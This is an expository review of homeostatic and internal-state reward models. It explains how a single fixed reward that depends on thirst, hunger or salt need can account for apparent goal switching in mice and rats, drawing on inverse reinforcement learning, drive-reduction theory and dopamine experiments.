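# Homeostatic and internal-state rewards as explanations of apparent goal switching

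## How can one unchanging reward look like changing goals?

In the study of animal behavior and in machine learning, a reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent (an animal, person or machine) does, with higher numbers for what the agent seeks. An internal-state reward is a reward function that takes the condition of the agent's body as one of its inputs, so water is worth a lot to a thirsty mouse and almost nothing to one that has just drunk its fill. Researchers call the reward homeostatic when the body works to keep that condition near a particular value, as it does with water, salt and temperature. Internal-state rewards offer one explanation of why animals and people seem to keep changing what they want.

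In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, for example, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let single mice explore a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends for a night. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day. One dead end held a spout that gave a small drop when a mouse poked it, and then nothing for 90 seconds. A mouse would run to the spout, drink its drop and leave, though it could have stayed. About nine times in ten it went on exploring after a drink, and it came back later for another drop. These ten mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and they kept exploring long after they had learned to run to the water in two seconds.

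On the switching-reward account, the mouse has separate reward functions for water, exploring and going home, and only one is active at a time. The hidden label for the active function is called the mode. On the fixed-reward account, the mouse has the same reward function all night, and thirst is one of its inputs. A drop of water lowers thirst, which makes the next drop worth less than exploring the maze. Thirst then gradually rises again.

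The maze results alone do not decide between the two accounts. They do not even show that a change in thirst made the mice leave the spout, since a mouse that had learned that the spout stays dry for 90 seconds would have reason to leave at any level of thirst. Nine other mice, with free water in their cage and none in the maze, spent 95% of their maze time exploring, so exploring was not just a way to pass the time between drinks. Both accounts therefore have to include some reward for exploring for its own sake.

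### The basic vocabulary

The state is whatever is true of the situation at a given moment and matters for what happens next. In most work on the maze it is simply the mouse's location. An action is something the agent can do there, such as turning left. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A policy is the agent's way of choosing: for each state, how likely it is to take each action. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give the standard formal version, in which the agent looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

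r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

All of this depends on the Markov property, which means that once you know the present state and the action, also knowing the past does not help you predict what comes next. Whether the property holds depends on how we describe the state as well as on the mouse. If the description leaves out something that matters, the property fails, and the past seems to matter because it contains information about what was left out.

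Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behavior that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behavior and infers the reward function. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow define the problem as inferring that function from the states, the actions, the transition function, the discount factor and a set of recorded paths. Most IRL methods assume that the reward function stays the same along a path. If the state is only a location, this assumption fits a mouse's behavior poorly, because a reward that depends only on place and action leads to the same mix of choices at a drinking spout whether the mouse drank ten seconds ago or an hour ago.

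Researchers have usually explained apparent goal switching by letting the reward change. Ashwood and colleagues build the reward from a few "goal maps", such as one for water and one for home, whose weights drift slowly over time. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, instead use separate modes, each with its own reward function, and a table of probabilities for moving between them. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, object that if the next mode depends only on the present one, the model cannot capture switches driven by things that build up with experience, such as fatigue and satiation. Their method uses a small neural network to estimate the mode from the path so far.

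The odd part of this line of work is its explanation of the switches. Ashwood and colleagues mention fatigue, satiation and curiosity. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) labels the two modes for the same maze "thirsty" and "tired". Ke and colleagues let the chance of a switch depend on the mouse's location, partly because a mouse far from the spout has probably been away for a while and may be thirsty again. Location stands in for thirst here, but thirst could be put into the model directly.

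### Putting thirst into the state

To do that, split the state in two. The external state s is what an observer can normally record, such as the mouse's location and the options open to it. The internal state h holds variables inside the agent, such as thirst. The reward function is then

r(s, h, a)

for action a, and the internal state follows its own rule,

h′ = f(h, s, a),

where h′ is the internal state one step later. The function r never changes. Its inputs do, and one of them is out of the observer's sight. Adding variables to the state until the present is enough to predict the future goes by the name of state augmentation.

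*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) also divides the full state into an internal and an external part, each with its own dynamics. Resources link the two parts, since the mouse has to move through the maze to change anything in its body. The paper cautions against taking "internal" and "external" too literally, because the border between an agent and its environment is often hard to draw. In its theory, the reward for an outcome is the amount by which the outcome reduces drive. Drive is a number that measures how far the internal state is from its set point, the value at which the need is fully met. This reward is one special case of r(s, h, a).

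The rule f matters as much as r does. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that if the internal state changes only when the agent acts, the agent can reach its set point once and then never act again. Real bodies use up water even while they sit still. Moerland and colleagues give about the simplest rule that avoids this problem, in which a bodily level rises by some amount when the agent consumes the right resource and falls a little at every other step.

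In an example with invented numbers, a mouse stands at a spout. At each step it can drink or take a short walk that ends back at the spout. Its thirst, h, is a whole number that starts at 2, and 0 means no thirst. A drink removes up to 2 units of thirst, and its reward is the number of units removed. A walk adds 1 unit of thirst, and its reward is always 1.5, net of this added thirst.

| Step | Place (s) | Thirst (h) | Reward for drinking | Reward for walking | Choice |
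|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spout | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | drink |
| 2 | spout | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | walk |
| 3 | spout | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | walk |
| 4 | spout | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | drink |

When the record includes the mouse's thirst, h, we don't need a changing goal to explain its behavior. The mouse drinks when h is 2 or more and walks otherwise. This rule is optimal for any discount factor below 1, and the behavior is Markovian in the pair (s, h).

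Without the thirst column, the table shows the same place at every step and the choices drink, walk, walk, drink. The mouse seems to want water, lose interest, and want it again. Knowing the last action isn't enough to predict the next one, because the mouse has just walked before both step 3 and step 4, yet it walks at step 3 and drinks at step 4. An observer has to look back two actions. If a drink lasted for fifty walks, the observer would have to look back fifty.

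History could therefore substitute for h, but it greatly increases the number of states. Ke and colleagues let the reward within each mode depend on the last few locations as well as the present one. Sheng and colleagues calculate that, in the maze, a history of just two locations turns 127 states into 16,129. A single number for thirst would add far fewer states, if it could be measured.

Sheng and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that crosses a grid towards a goal. A hidden "frustration" counter goes up by one each time the agent meets a barrier, and the chance of giving up is 15% after one barrier, 30% after two, and 90% from six onward. They call the switching "provably non-Markovian", which is true for an observer who cannot see the counter, but including the counter in the state makes the process Markovian. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian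 Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) likewise uses "non-Markovian" for a reward that depends on more than the current state. In this sense, a reward that depends on thirst is non-Markovian only if thirst is not counted as part of the current state.

### Older roots

The idea that bodily needs feed a single process of choice is much older than IRL. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that a need is a departure of the body from its best condition, that needs give rise to drive, and that animals learn to do what reduces drive. Laurencon and colleagues point out that animals also eat and drink before they need to, which a theory based only on present deficits cannot explain. An agent that maximizes discounted future reward can behave this way, because it has a reason to act on thirst it expects to feel later.

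Ethologists, who study animal behavior, approached the question through evolution. McFarland (1977), in *Decision making in animals*, treated when to feed, court and sleep as a single optimization problem whose solution could be compared with the animal's actual behavior. In 1981, David McFarland and Alasdair Houston published *Quantitative Ethology: The State Space Approach*, which modeled sequences of behavior using the animal's internal state. Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, credits them with describing the "inverse optimality approach", which assumes that the animal is maximizing something and infers what it is from the animal's choices. Computer scientists formalized recognizably the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, nearly twenty years later.

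Grafen chose to leave internal states out of his model, and his reasons still have force. Hunger has a fairly clear measure, which is how much the animal would eat now if it could eat freely, but it is much harder to say what the state is for play or sleep. Grafen was writing for research on animal welfare, where the question is often how much an activity like play matters to a captive animal, and he did not want to favor feeding merely because its state is easy to define. So his model scores each activity by how long the animal does it and how long it goes without, with the length of the gap taking the place of h. I think this shows that it is easier to write down r(s, h, a) than to find a believable h.

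In a 1986 passage that the philosopher Spurrett quotes, John McNamara and Houston argued that any evolutionary explanation of behavior has to find a "common currency" for the costs and benefits of different actions. An animal can't choose well between a drink and a nap unless the two are comparable. Their later framework made the role of the internal state explicit. An action that adds nothing directly to reproductive success can still be worth taking because it changes the animal's state. Working back from the end of a period gives the best action for every state and time.

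Switching models and internal-state reward models both existed before anyone fitted either to mice in a maze. The textbook chapter *A model for animal behaviour which incorporates feedback* describes work from 1995 in which Iain MacDonald and David Raubenheimer treated an animal's motivational state as a hidden state that changes at random.

### Where the two accounts come apart

The disagreement disappears trivially if the mode is treated as an internal variable and included in h, because a set of switching rewards then becomes one fixed reward. So the claim that the reward is fixed has very little content by itself. It gains some when h is tied to something in the body, with a rule f for what raises and lowers it.

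A model that switches between goals at random can get the timing of behavior wrong. In the four-step example, the mouse always takes exactly two walks between drinks. Suppose a researcher fits two modes, "water" and "explore", with a fixed chance of switching at each step. To match the average of two walks, the chance of leaving the explore mode after each walk has to be one half. Half of all runs of walking would then last one walk, and only a quarter would last two. A model that reads the whole history, like the one Sheng and colleagues use, could learn to switch after two walks, and would then make the same predictions as a model based on thirst.

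A model that uses only recorded places and actions has a harder time matching the fixed reward's predictions when an experimenter changes thirst directly. If an experimenter secretly puts 2 units of water into the mouse's stomach just before step 4, thirst drops to 0. The fixed reward then predicts, without refitting, that the mouse will walk twice more and put off drinking until step 6. The other model doesn't predict this delay, because nothing in the record has changed. Hutchinson and McNamara, in *Ways to test stochastic dynamic programming models empirically*, recommend examining the link from state to behavior directly wherever both are measurable, which would be useful here. The labyrinth study comes close to such a test, but the mice with free water in their cage also had a spout that gave them nothing, so the two groups differed both in thirst and in what the maze offered.

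The accounts also have different implications for how to help the mouse. Suppose a keeper sees it take two walks in a row, concludes that it no longer cares for water, and removes the spout. The mouse then loses the drink it would have wanted next. A keeper with a decent switching model would avoid that mistake, since the model includes a return to the water mode. The accounts differ on whether water given by another route could replace the spout. If the mouse's desire for water follows its thirst, it could, at least as far as the reward for relieving thirst goes. If the water mode recurs on its own schedule, the mouse will look for the spout anyway.

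A keeper with a small budget may need to know how much the mouse values a drop of water relative to exploring. A single reward function determines this relative value at each level of thirst. In the example, a full drink is worth a third more than a walk when h is 2, and a walk is worth 50% more than a drink when h is 1. If several reward functions take turns, the relative value may be undefined, because, as Ashwood and colleagues note, adding a constant to all the rewards at a given moment leaves the policy unchanged. If each mode plans only for itself, a researcher could add ten to every reward in the water mode and the mouse would behave exactly as before. The keeper then couldn't infer the relative value of water and exploring from the mouse's behavior and would need another source for it.

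## How does homeostatic reinforcement learning turn needs into reward?

A single reward function specifies the value of a drop of water at every level of thirst, but someone has to define that function. In most reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the rewards. That doesn't work for animals, and defining reward as whatever animals seek makes the claim that they seek reward circular. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin (2011) proposed defining an outcome's reward by its effect on bodily quantities such as temperature or blood salt, which a physiologist can measure without observing the animal's choices. Their fuller account, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), contains the proof and most of the tests.

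### From deficit to drive

The theory describes the internal state as a list of numbers, H = (h₁, …, h_N), one for each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose, water or temperature. The set point H* lists their best values. The drive is

D(H) = (Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

In words, take the size of each deviation, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The exponents n and m are free parameters. An outcome K = (k₁, …, k_N) is the amount by which an event changes each quantity, so a meal moves the body from H to H + K. Its reward is the drop in drive:

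r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only food matters and n = 4 and m = 2, which makes the drive the square of the food deficit. An animal three units short of food has a drive of 9. The first unit it eats lowers the drive to 4 and gives a reward of 5. The second unit gives 3 and the third gives 1. A fourth would push the animal one unit past its set point and give a reward of −1.

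Any standard learning algorithm can work with this reward, as long as the states it learns about combine H with the external state. Hull's drive theory had trouble explaining why animals work for a light that comes on before food, or why people work for money, since neither reduces a drive. Reinforcement learning solves this problem by passing value back from the food to whatever predicts it.

### Why collecting reward keeps the body stable

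Write Dₜ for the drive at step t. The discounted rewards along a path are

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once at the end of a step and once, discounted a little more, at the start of the next. D₁ enters as −D₁ + γD₁, D₂ as −γD₂ + γ²D₂, and so on. Collecting the terms gives

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the same behavior maximizes discounted reward and minimizes the discounted sum of drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. The same algebra works for paths that never settle there, as long as the drive stays bounded.

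The result fails without discounting. Suppose two animals both start with a drive of 3 and reach a drive of 0 by the end of three steps. One animal's drive falls to 0 on the first step and stays there, giving rewards of 3, 0 and 0. The other's rises to 5, stays there for a step and then drops to 0, giving rewards of −2, 0 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 3 and 2.05. With γ = 1, which means no discounting, both totals are 3 because the rewards sum to the starting drive minus the final drive. An animal then loses no reward for time spent close to death, as long as it recovers.

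In Keramati and Gutkin's model, discounting the future is necessary because they define reward as a change in drive. An agent that instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would avoid the detour through 5 without discounting. Their proof therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that discounting has a physiological purpose.

The link between these two kinds of agent comes from engineering. Designers of reinforcement learners often add extra rewards to speed up learning, at the risk of teaching the wrong behavior. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that one kind of bonus is safe, namely γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the "potential" Φ can be any function of the state. Along a path these bonuses add up to a constant, so they leave the best policy unchanged. Yoshida and colleagues note that homeostatic reward is related to this technique, known as potential-based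 reward shaping. With Φ = −D, the relation is

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁.

The bracketed term is a shaping bonus whose discounted sum is D₀ whatever the animal does. The other term is a penalty at each step, proportional to the drive. An animal rewarded for reducing its drive therefore has the same optimal behavior as one that is only penalized for having it, and an observer could not use a record of optimal choices to tell which is which. At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and only the bonus remains.

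The theorem also requires the reward to count every change in the body, losses as well as meals. Suppose an animal loses one unit of food per step and its drive is again the squared deficit. If only meals count, an animal that eats one unit at every step gets a reward of 1 per step. One that waits three steps and then eats three units gets 9, or 3 per step, so maximizing reward would mean going hungry on purpose. Counting the losses removes this advantage, because the rise in deficit from 0 to 3 gives a total reward of −9.

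The proof doesn't depend on the formula for D, so it would hold even if D measured something unrelated to bodily needs, such as the distance to a tree. The theory's specific predictions about hunger and thirst must therefore come from the shape of the drive.

### What the shape of the drive adds

Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which has four consequences for the value of an outcome below the set point. The derivation uses xᵢ for the deficit in need i and S for the sum of all the xᵢⁿ, so the drive is S^(1/m). A dose k that serves need j without overshooting replaces xⱼⁿ with (xⱼ − k)ⁿ, giving a new sum Sₖ. The reward is the drop in drive, S^(1/m) − Sₖ^(1/m).

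A bigger dose makes Sₖ smaller, so it is worth more. This needs no special exponents.

Value also rises with deprivation. The slope of the drive with respect to xⱼ is (n/m) xⱼⁿ⁻¹ S^(1/m − 1), and this slope gets steeper as xⱼ grows if

(n − 1)C + (n/m − 1)xⱼⁿ > 0,

where C is the part of S that comes from the other needs. With n > m the condition always holds for a real deficit. A hungrier animal is on a steeper part of the curve, so the same mouthful brings its drive down further. The same steepening makes value concave in the dose, meaning that each further mouthful adds less than the one before, since the animal moves towards the flat part of the curve as it eats.

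The value of food falls when an unrelated need grows. The rate at which the reward changes with another deficit xᵢ is

(n/m) xᵢⁿ⁻¹ (S^(1/m − 1) − Sₖ^(1/m − 1)).

Because m > 1, the exponent 1/m − 1 is negative, and because S is larger than Sₖ, the bracket is negative too. In an example with n = 4 and m = 2, an animal cuts its food deficit from 3 to 2 while its water deficit stays the same:

| Water deficit | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward for the food |
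|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 9.85 | 5.66 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 18.36 | 16.49 | 1.87 |

The food and the hunger are the same in each row, but severe thirst reduces the food's value by more than 60%. An observer who can't see the water deficit might conclude that the animal has lost interest in food. The same drive function determines how an animal with both needs should choose between food and water.

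Other exponents lose some of these effects. With m = 1, each need contributes separately, and thirst does not affect the value of food. With m = n and a single need, the drive equals the size of the deficit, so a mouthful of food is worth the same however hungry the animal is. The online text of the 2014 article prints the inequality for unrelated needs with its sign reversed, although the surrounding words describe the effect correctly. It also wrongly gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. Yoshida and colleagues, who swap the two letters, give the correct sign and the correct Euclidean case, m = n = 2.

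Concave value implies risk aversion. With a food deficit of 3 and no thirst, a certain unit of food is worth 5. A coin toss between nothing and two units delivers the same amount of food on average but has an average worth of only 4. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, the agent learned to stay in a compartment with steady food and avoid one with the same average but more variation.

Real animals behave in roughly these ways. Rats work harder for larger rewards and when they are hungrier, a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behavior. But researchers already knew all this, and Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents that would reproduce it, so a better test of the theory is where its predictions differ from those of rival models. Several earlier models calculate reward by multiplying the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation. The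 drive formula gives approximately the same result for small doses, but not for large ones. If a slightly hungry animal has to eat a whole meal or none of it, the earlier models assign a huge meal more reward than a modest one, while the drive formula assigns it less, because the huge meal would take the animal past its setpoint.

The theory also predicts that if an animal keeps itself supplied by pressing a lever, and each press suddenly delivers an eighth of the usual amount, the animal will press in a short burst and then settle into a steady, faster rate. The burst occurs because the animal waits as long as usual before its next press, receives far too little, and has to catch up. A thermostat-like controller, which presses whenever the level drops below a threshold, would move to the faster rate with no burst.

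### Acting before the need arises

An old objection to Hull is that animals act before they need to. Keramati and Gutkin answer it with an experiment published by Mansfield and Cunningham in 1980. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. When a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, the drop was large on the first day and shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

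At the moment of the cue the rat's temperature is fine, so warming up increases its drive at first but reduces it later, when the ethanol cools the body. Suppose ethanol lowers temperature by two degrees, the early response raises it by one, and drive is the squared deviation. A rat that does nothing has a drive of 0 and then 4, while one that warms up has a drive of 1 both times. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sums are 3.6 and 1.9, so warming up is better. If drive were the absolute deviation, the sums would be 1.8 and 1.9, and doing nothing would be slightly better. In this example, anticipation depends on how drive grows with deviation as well as on foresight.

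The simulated agents also learned to make the warming response, a good match with the rats. The match is partly built in, because Keramati and Gutkin gave the agents a ready-made warming response and tested only whether they would learn to choose it. They also make a bolder prediction that animals can learn deliberate acts of this kind, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. Theories that treat anticipation as a reflex do not predict this.

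### Water in the mouth and water in the stomach

The mouse at the spout raised the question of whether water delivered another way could replace a drink. An experiment that McFarland published in 1969, and that Keramati and Gutkin model, helps answer this. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. In the first group, pecking at the yellow key rose quickly and then declined. The second group never pecked the yellow key much, although each peck relieved their thirst.

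If reward were the actual drop in drive, both groups should have learned. Keramati and Gutkin therefore separate the true effect of an outcome, K, from the animal's estimate of it, K̂, which it forms from taste and feel in the mouth. Reward depends on the estimate,

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂),

while the body changes by the true amount, to H + K. Water through the tube has no taste, so K̂ is zero and the animal learns nothing. But the water still counts towards satiation. When McFarland delivered different proportions of the water by the two routes, the animals stopped responding after the same total. In the group that drank by mouth, the rise in pecking reflects learning about the key, and the fall reflects the end of thirst.

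The explanation depends heavily on the estimate K̂, since setting it to zero for the tube nearly guarantees the result. K̂ also explains why dopamine neurons respond to food immediately, long before digestion, and why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but isn't. The finding about total intake matters more for the choice between fixed and switching rewards. Water that reaches the stomach unnoticed reduces the animal's later efforts to drink, as expected if reward depends on thirst.

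People and animals often keep eating very tasty food after they are full, when drive reduction would make eating it a punishment. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus T to the food's reward. They show that, for a squared drive, this is the same as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount each mouthful adds. If K is 1 and T is 2, a full animal eats one more mouthful and then stops. They also show that an animal that underestimates how full it is by the same amount would behave the same way. Someone who sees only the eating can't tell whether the food is delicious, the set point is high or the animal misjudges its own state.

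The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity. Its creators list novelty and social contact among the cases they can't yet handle, so it doesn't yet explain why the labyrinth mice explore.

### An appetite for salt

Sodium is a good test because the same taste repels an animal that has enough salt and attracts one that lacks it. Rats short of sodium choose sodium chloride over potassium chloride. Lithium does nothing for the shortage, but they drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, probably because it excites the same taste fibers. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) modeled a single need, with a K̂ that starts above zero and changes with experience. They tuned the model until potassium solution made up about a tenth of what the simulated rats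 drank, as in real rats.

They then compared the model with dopamine recordings they had not used to tune it. Many researchers think dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In both the rats and the model, the first five squirts of salt solution produced a larger signal than the next five. Sodium and lithium produced a clear signal, but potassium did not.

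The comparison is encouraging, but it is not a demanding test of the model. Sodium and lithium share one taste estimate in the model, so its results for the two are almost bound to be similar. The recordings came from five or six rats per condition, so the lack of a significant difference between model and data is weak evidence that they agree. The model's reward also omits the sodium the body loses between drinks, so the stability theorem doesn't strictly apply to these agents.

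In a prediction that goes beyond the existing data, simulated rats that can get only lithium chloride gradually learn that it doesn't help and stop drinking it. Testing this on real rats would need care, because lithium chloride also makes them ill, and researchers routinely use it to teach rats to avoid a taste.

Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, extended the model to both water and sodium. They simulated mice that could drink from a bottle of plain water or a bottle of salt water. As in real mice, the simulated mice that lacked sodium drank mostly salt water, those that lacked water drank mostly plain water with some salt water, those that lacked both drank a lot of each, and those that lacked neither drank little.

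Their paper also models a finding that is hard to explain if behavior simply tracks need. Sodium-depleted mice that received salt water directly into the stomach before a ten-minute test drank about as much salt water as mice that had received none. A salty taste in the mouth during the test did reduce their drinking. The model reproduces this by assuming that the infusion had met half the need by the start of the test. Uchida and colleagues suggest that stomach infusions of water and salt may affect thirst and salt appetite at different speeds. If so, the internal variable that governs salt drinking over ten minutes lags well behind the contents of the stomach, and experimenters who change the need directly have to wait for that variable to change.

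### Hunger, thirst and dopamine

If needs set the size of rewards, the brain's reward signals should change with them, particularly for the outcome the animal needs. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested both points in the same mice. One tone signaled that a nose poke into one port would bring a food pellet, and another signaled that a poke into a second port would bring water. The tones came in random order. After a night without food, the mice earned the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they earned it on 28% of food trials and 70% of water trials.

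Dopamine activity followed the same pattern. In thirsty mice, the peak response was 8.4 standardized units to the water tone and 4.4 to the food tone. In hungry mice, it was 7.6 to the food tone and 4.6 to the water tone. Most neurons responded to both tones, so need seems to change how strongly a largely shared population of dopamine neurons responds to each cue, rather than engaging separate sets for food and water.

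The researchers then induced hunger artificially by giving well-fed mice a drug that activated AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that promote hunger. The mice earned food on 65% of food trials, up from 22%. Their average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1, while their response to the water tone did not change significantly. Their training and the box were the same as before, so a model that uses only recorded places and actions could not have predicted the change. A researcher who measured the mice's energy reserves would also have predicted the wrong behavior, because the mice had no shortage of energy. For the drive to explain what they did, the variable h must represent the brain's signal of need, which usually follows the body's actual need but did not here.

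Mice with free access to food and water still showed dopamine responses to both tones and worked for food on about a fifth of the trials, although the homeostatic formula predicts that an animal at its set point gets no reward from either. Some of the value must therefore remain without a need, whether as a bonus for taste or as a habit. Satiation does lower the response quickly, however. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024), a food cue triggered less dopamine release immediately after rats were fed to satiety, before they had experienced the cue and the food together again. For salt, the response can even change direction. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the taste of salt pushed dopamine activity below its baseline in rats with enough sodium but produced large peaks in rats that lacked it.

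### Must an animal taste the outcome again?

The most serious objection comes from lever-pressing experiments. In the formula, an outcome's value changes as soon as H does, but animals in these experiments often keep working for food as if their need had stayed the same.

In one experiment that *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) reviews, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards, so that they could not learn anything new from the results. The rats performed the action that had earned sugar solution more only if they had already drunk the solution while thirsty, even though thirst should have made them prefer the action that had brought liquid.

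The same holds within a single need. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. The rats pressed as much as before unless they had eaten the pellets while less hungry. *Animal emotion* describes 1992 experiments by Balleine in which rats that had learned while full did not press more when hungry until they had tried the food while hungry. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same for rats that went from very thirsty to slightly thirsty. An animal has to learn by experience what an outcome is worth in a given state, a process these researchers call incentive learning.

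Homeostatic reinforcement learning comes in two versions, and neither matches the rats' behavior. In the simpler version, the agent stores a value for each action in each internal state. To learn that pressing the lever is no longer worth much when it is full, it would have to press the lever and collect the food while full, whereas the rats only had to eat the food. In the other version, the agent stores what each action delivers and calculates how much that would reduce its drive in its present state. It would stop pressing as soon as it was full, without first having to eat the food as the rats did.

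A defender of the theory can explain the switch from hunger to thirst. A rat that has drunk sugar solution only when hungry may not know that it quenches thirst, in which case its estimate K̂ lacks the water part. The pellet result is harder to explain, because a rat that has eaten pellets when hungry knows what they do for hunger, yet it keeps pressing when its hunger is gone. The theory could make the estimate specific to the state in which the animal learned it, but it would then lose much of its power to predict behavior in new states.

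However, the change was instant in an experiment reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). The rats had never lacked salt. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, a pump squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from this lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which was followed by sugar, and ignored a third, which was followed by nothing.

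After at least 50 such pairings, the rats received injections that caused a sodium shortage, a state they had never been in. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and chewed it, even though the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behavior towards the other two levers hardly changed. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, again without having tasted the strong solution in between.

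A fixed reward function that depends on internal state predicts this reversal. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, a salt dose of 2 gives a reward of −4 to an animal at its set point and +8 to one with a deficit of 3. A switching model fitted to the training days would have included only avoidance of the salt lever, because the rats had never shown anything else. A researcher would have had to add a salt-seeking mode for reasons outside the training data to predict the reversal.

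But the result is also a problem for homeostatic models that learn stored values. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that preferences in their model take time to switch and that the model may need an extra mechanism. Robinson and Berridge prefer a model in which the animal learns a cue's value while in its usual state, and the brain adjusts that value when the cue reappears. Their adjustment adds log κ, where κ is 1 in the usual state and much larger during a salt shortage. A single κ for all cues would have made the third lever attractive too, so the adjustment has to depend on which outcome the cue predicts.

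Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give a simple way to do this. The animal learns a separate value Vᵢ for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and combines them according to its present needs:

V = Σ mᵢVᵢ,

where mᵢ is the current weight of need i. When salt runs low, the weight on salt turns from negative to positive, and every cue that predicts salt changes value at once. The model reproduces the behavior of Robinson and Berridge's rats. It is also close to the drive formula. For small outcomes, the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's theory is approximately the sum of each kᵢ times the slope of the drive in that need, so the weight mᵢ can be read as that slope, which changes sign at the set point.

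The drawback of this speed is that the weights describe only present needs. A rat at normal temperature gives no weight to warmth when it sees the cue for ethanol, so it has no reason to warm itself in advance. Keramati and Gutkin make the same criticism of Berridge's model. An agent that tracks how its internal state will develop can anticipate its needs, but it has more to learn.

Reward Bases does not explain the lever experiments either, since its values should change as soon as the weights do. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the results differ because the animals had learned different things. Their rats had learned that a lever predicts salt, which they received without having to do anything, while the animals in the incentive learning experiments had learned that their own action earns an outcome. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, likewise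 hold that hunger and thirst affect behavior both through learned associations between stimuli and outcomes and through incentive learning.

The division isn't absolute. Robinson and Berridge cite a 1968 study in which sodium shortage directly increased pressing on a lever that had earned salt, although the lever was also a cue for salt. Salt may also be a special case, since animals seem to recognize it without much learning.

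All of this can happen with a fixed reward function. The rats that kept pressing for pellets may well have had a reward function that gave food a low value as soon as they were full, while the estimate that guided their pressing had not yet been updated. Actions then lag behind rewards after a change of state, so an observer who infers an animal's current reward from its lever presses will sometimes recover the value food had before the change.

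## Does a fixed reward predict long bouts, and do animals show them?

Animals that need both food and water usually eat for a while and then drink for a while. An unbroken run of choices that serve the same need is called a bout. The simplest prediction of the drive formula does not seem to match this pattern. With the exponents that Keramati and Gutkin chose, a unit of food or water lowers the drive most when it serves the larger deficit. An agent that always takes the more valuable unit will therefore serve its larger need until the two are equal, and then alternate between small amounts of food and water.

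In an example with n = 4 and m = 2, an agent lacks four units of food and four of water, and each choice supplies one unit. The agent is greedy, meaning that it considers only the reward for the next unit. It eats first, and when the two options tie, it repeats its last choice. The table shows its choices with no penalty for switching between food and water, and with a penalty of 4 units of reward per switch.

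| Choice | Free changes | Food and water deficits left | Changes cost 4 | Food and water deficits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eat | 3, 4 | eat | 3, 4 |
| 2 | drink | 3, 3 | eat | 2, 4 |
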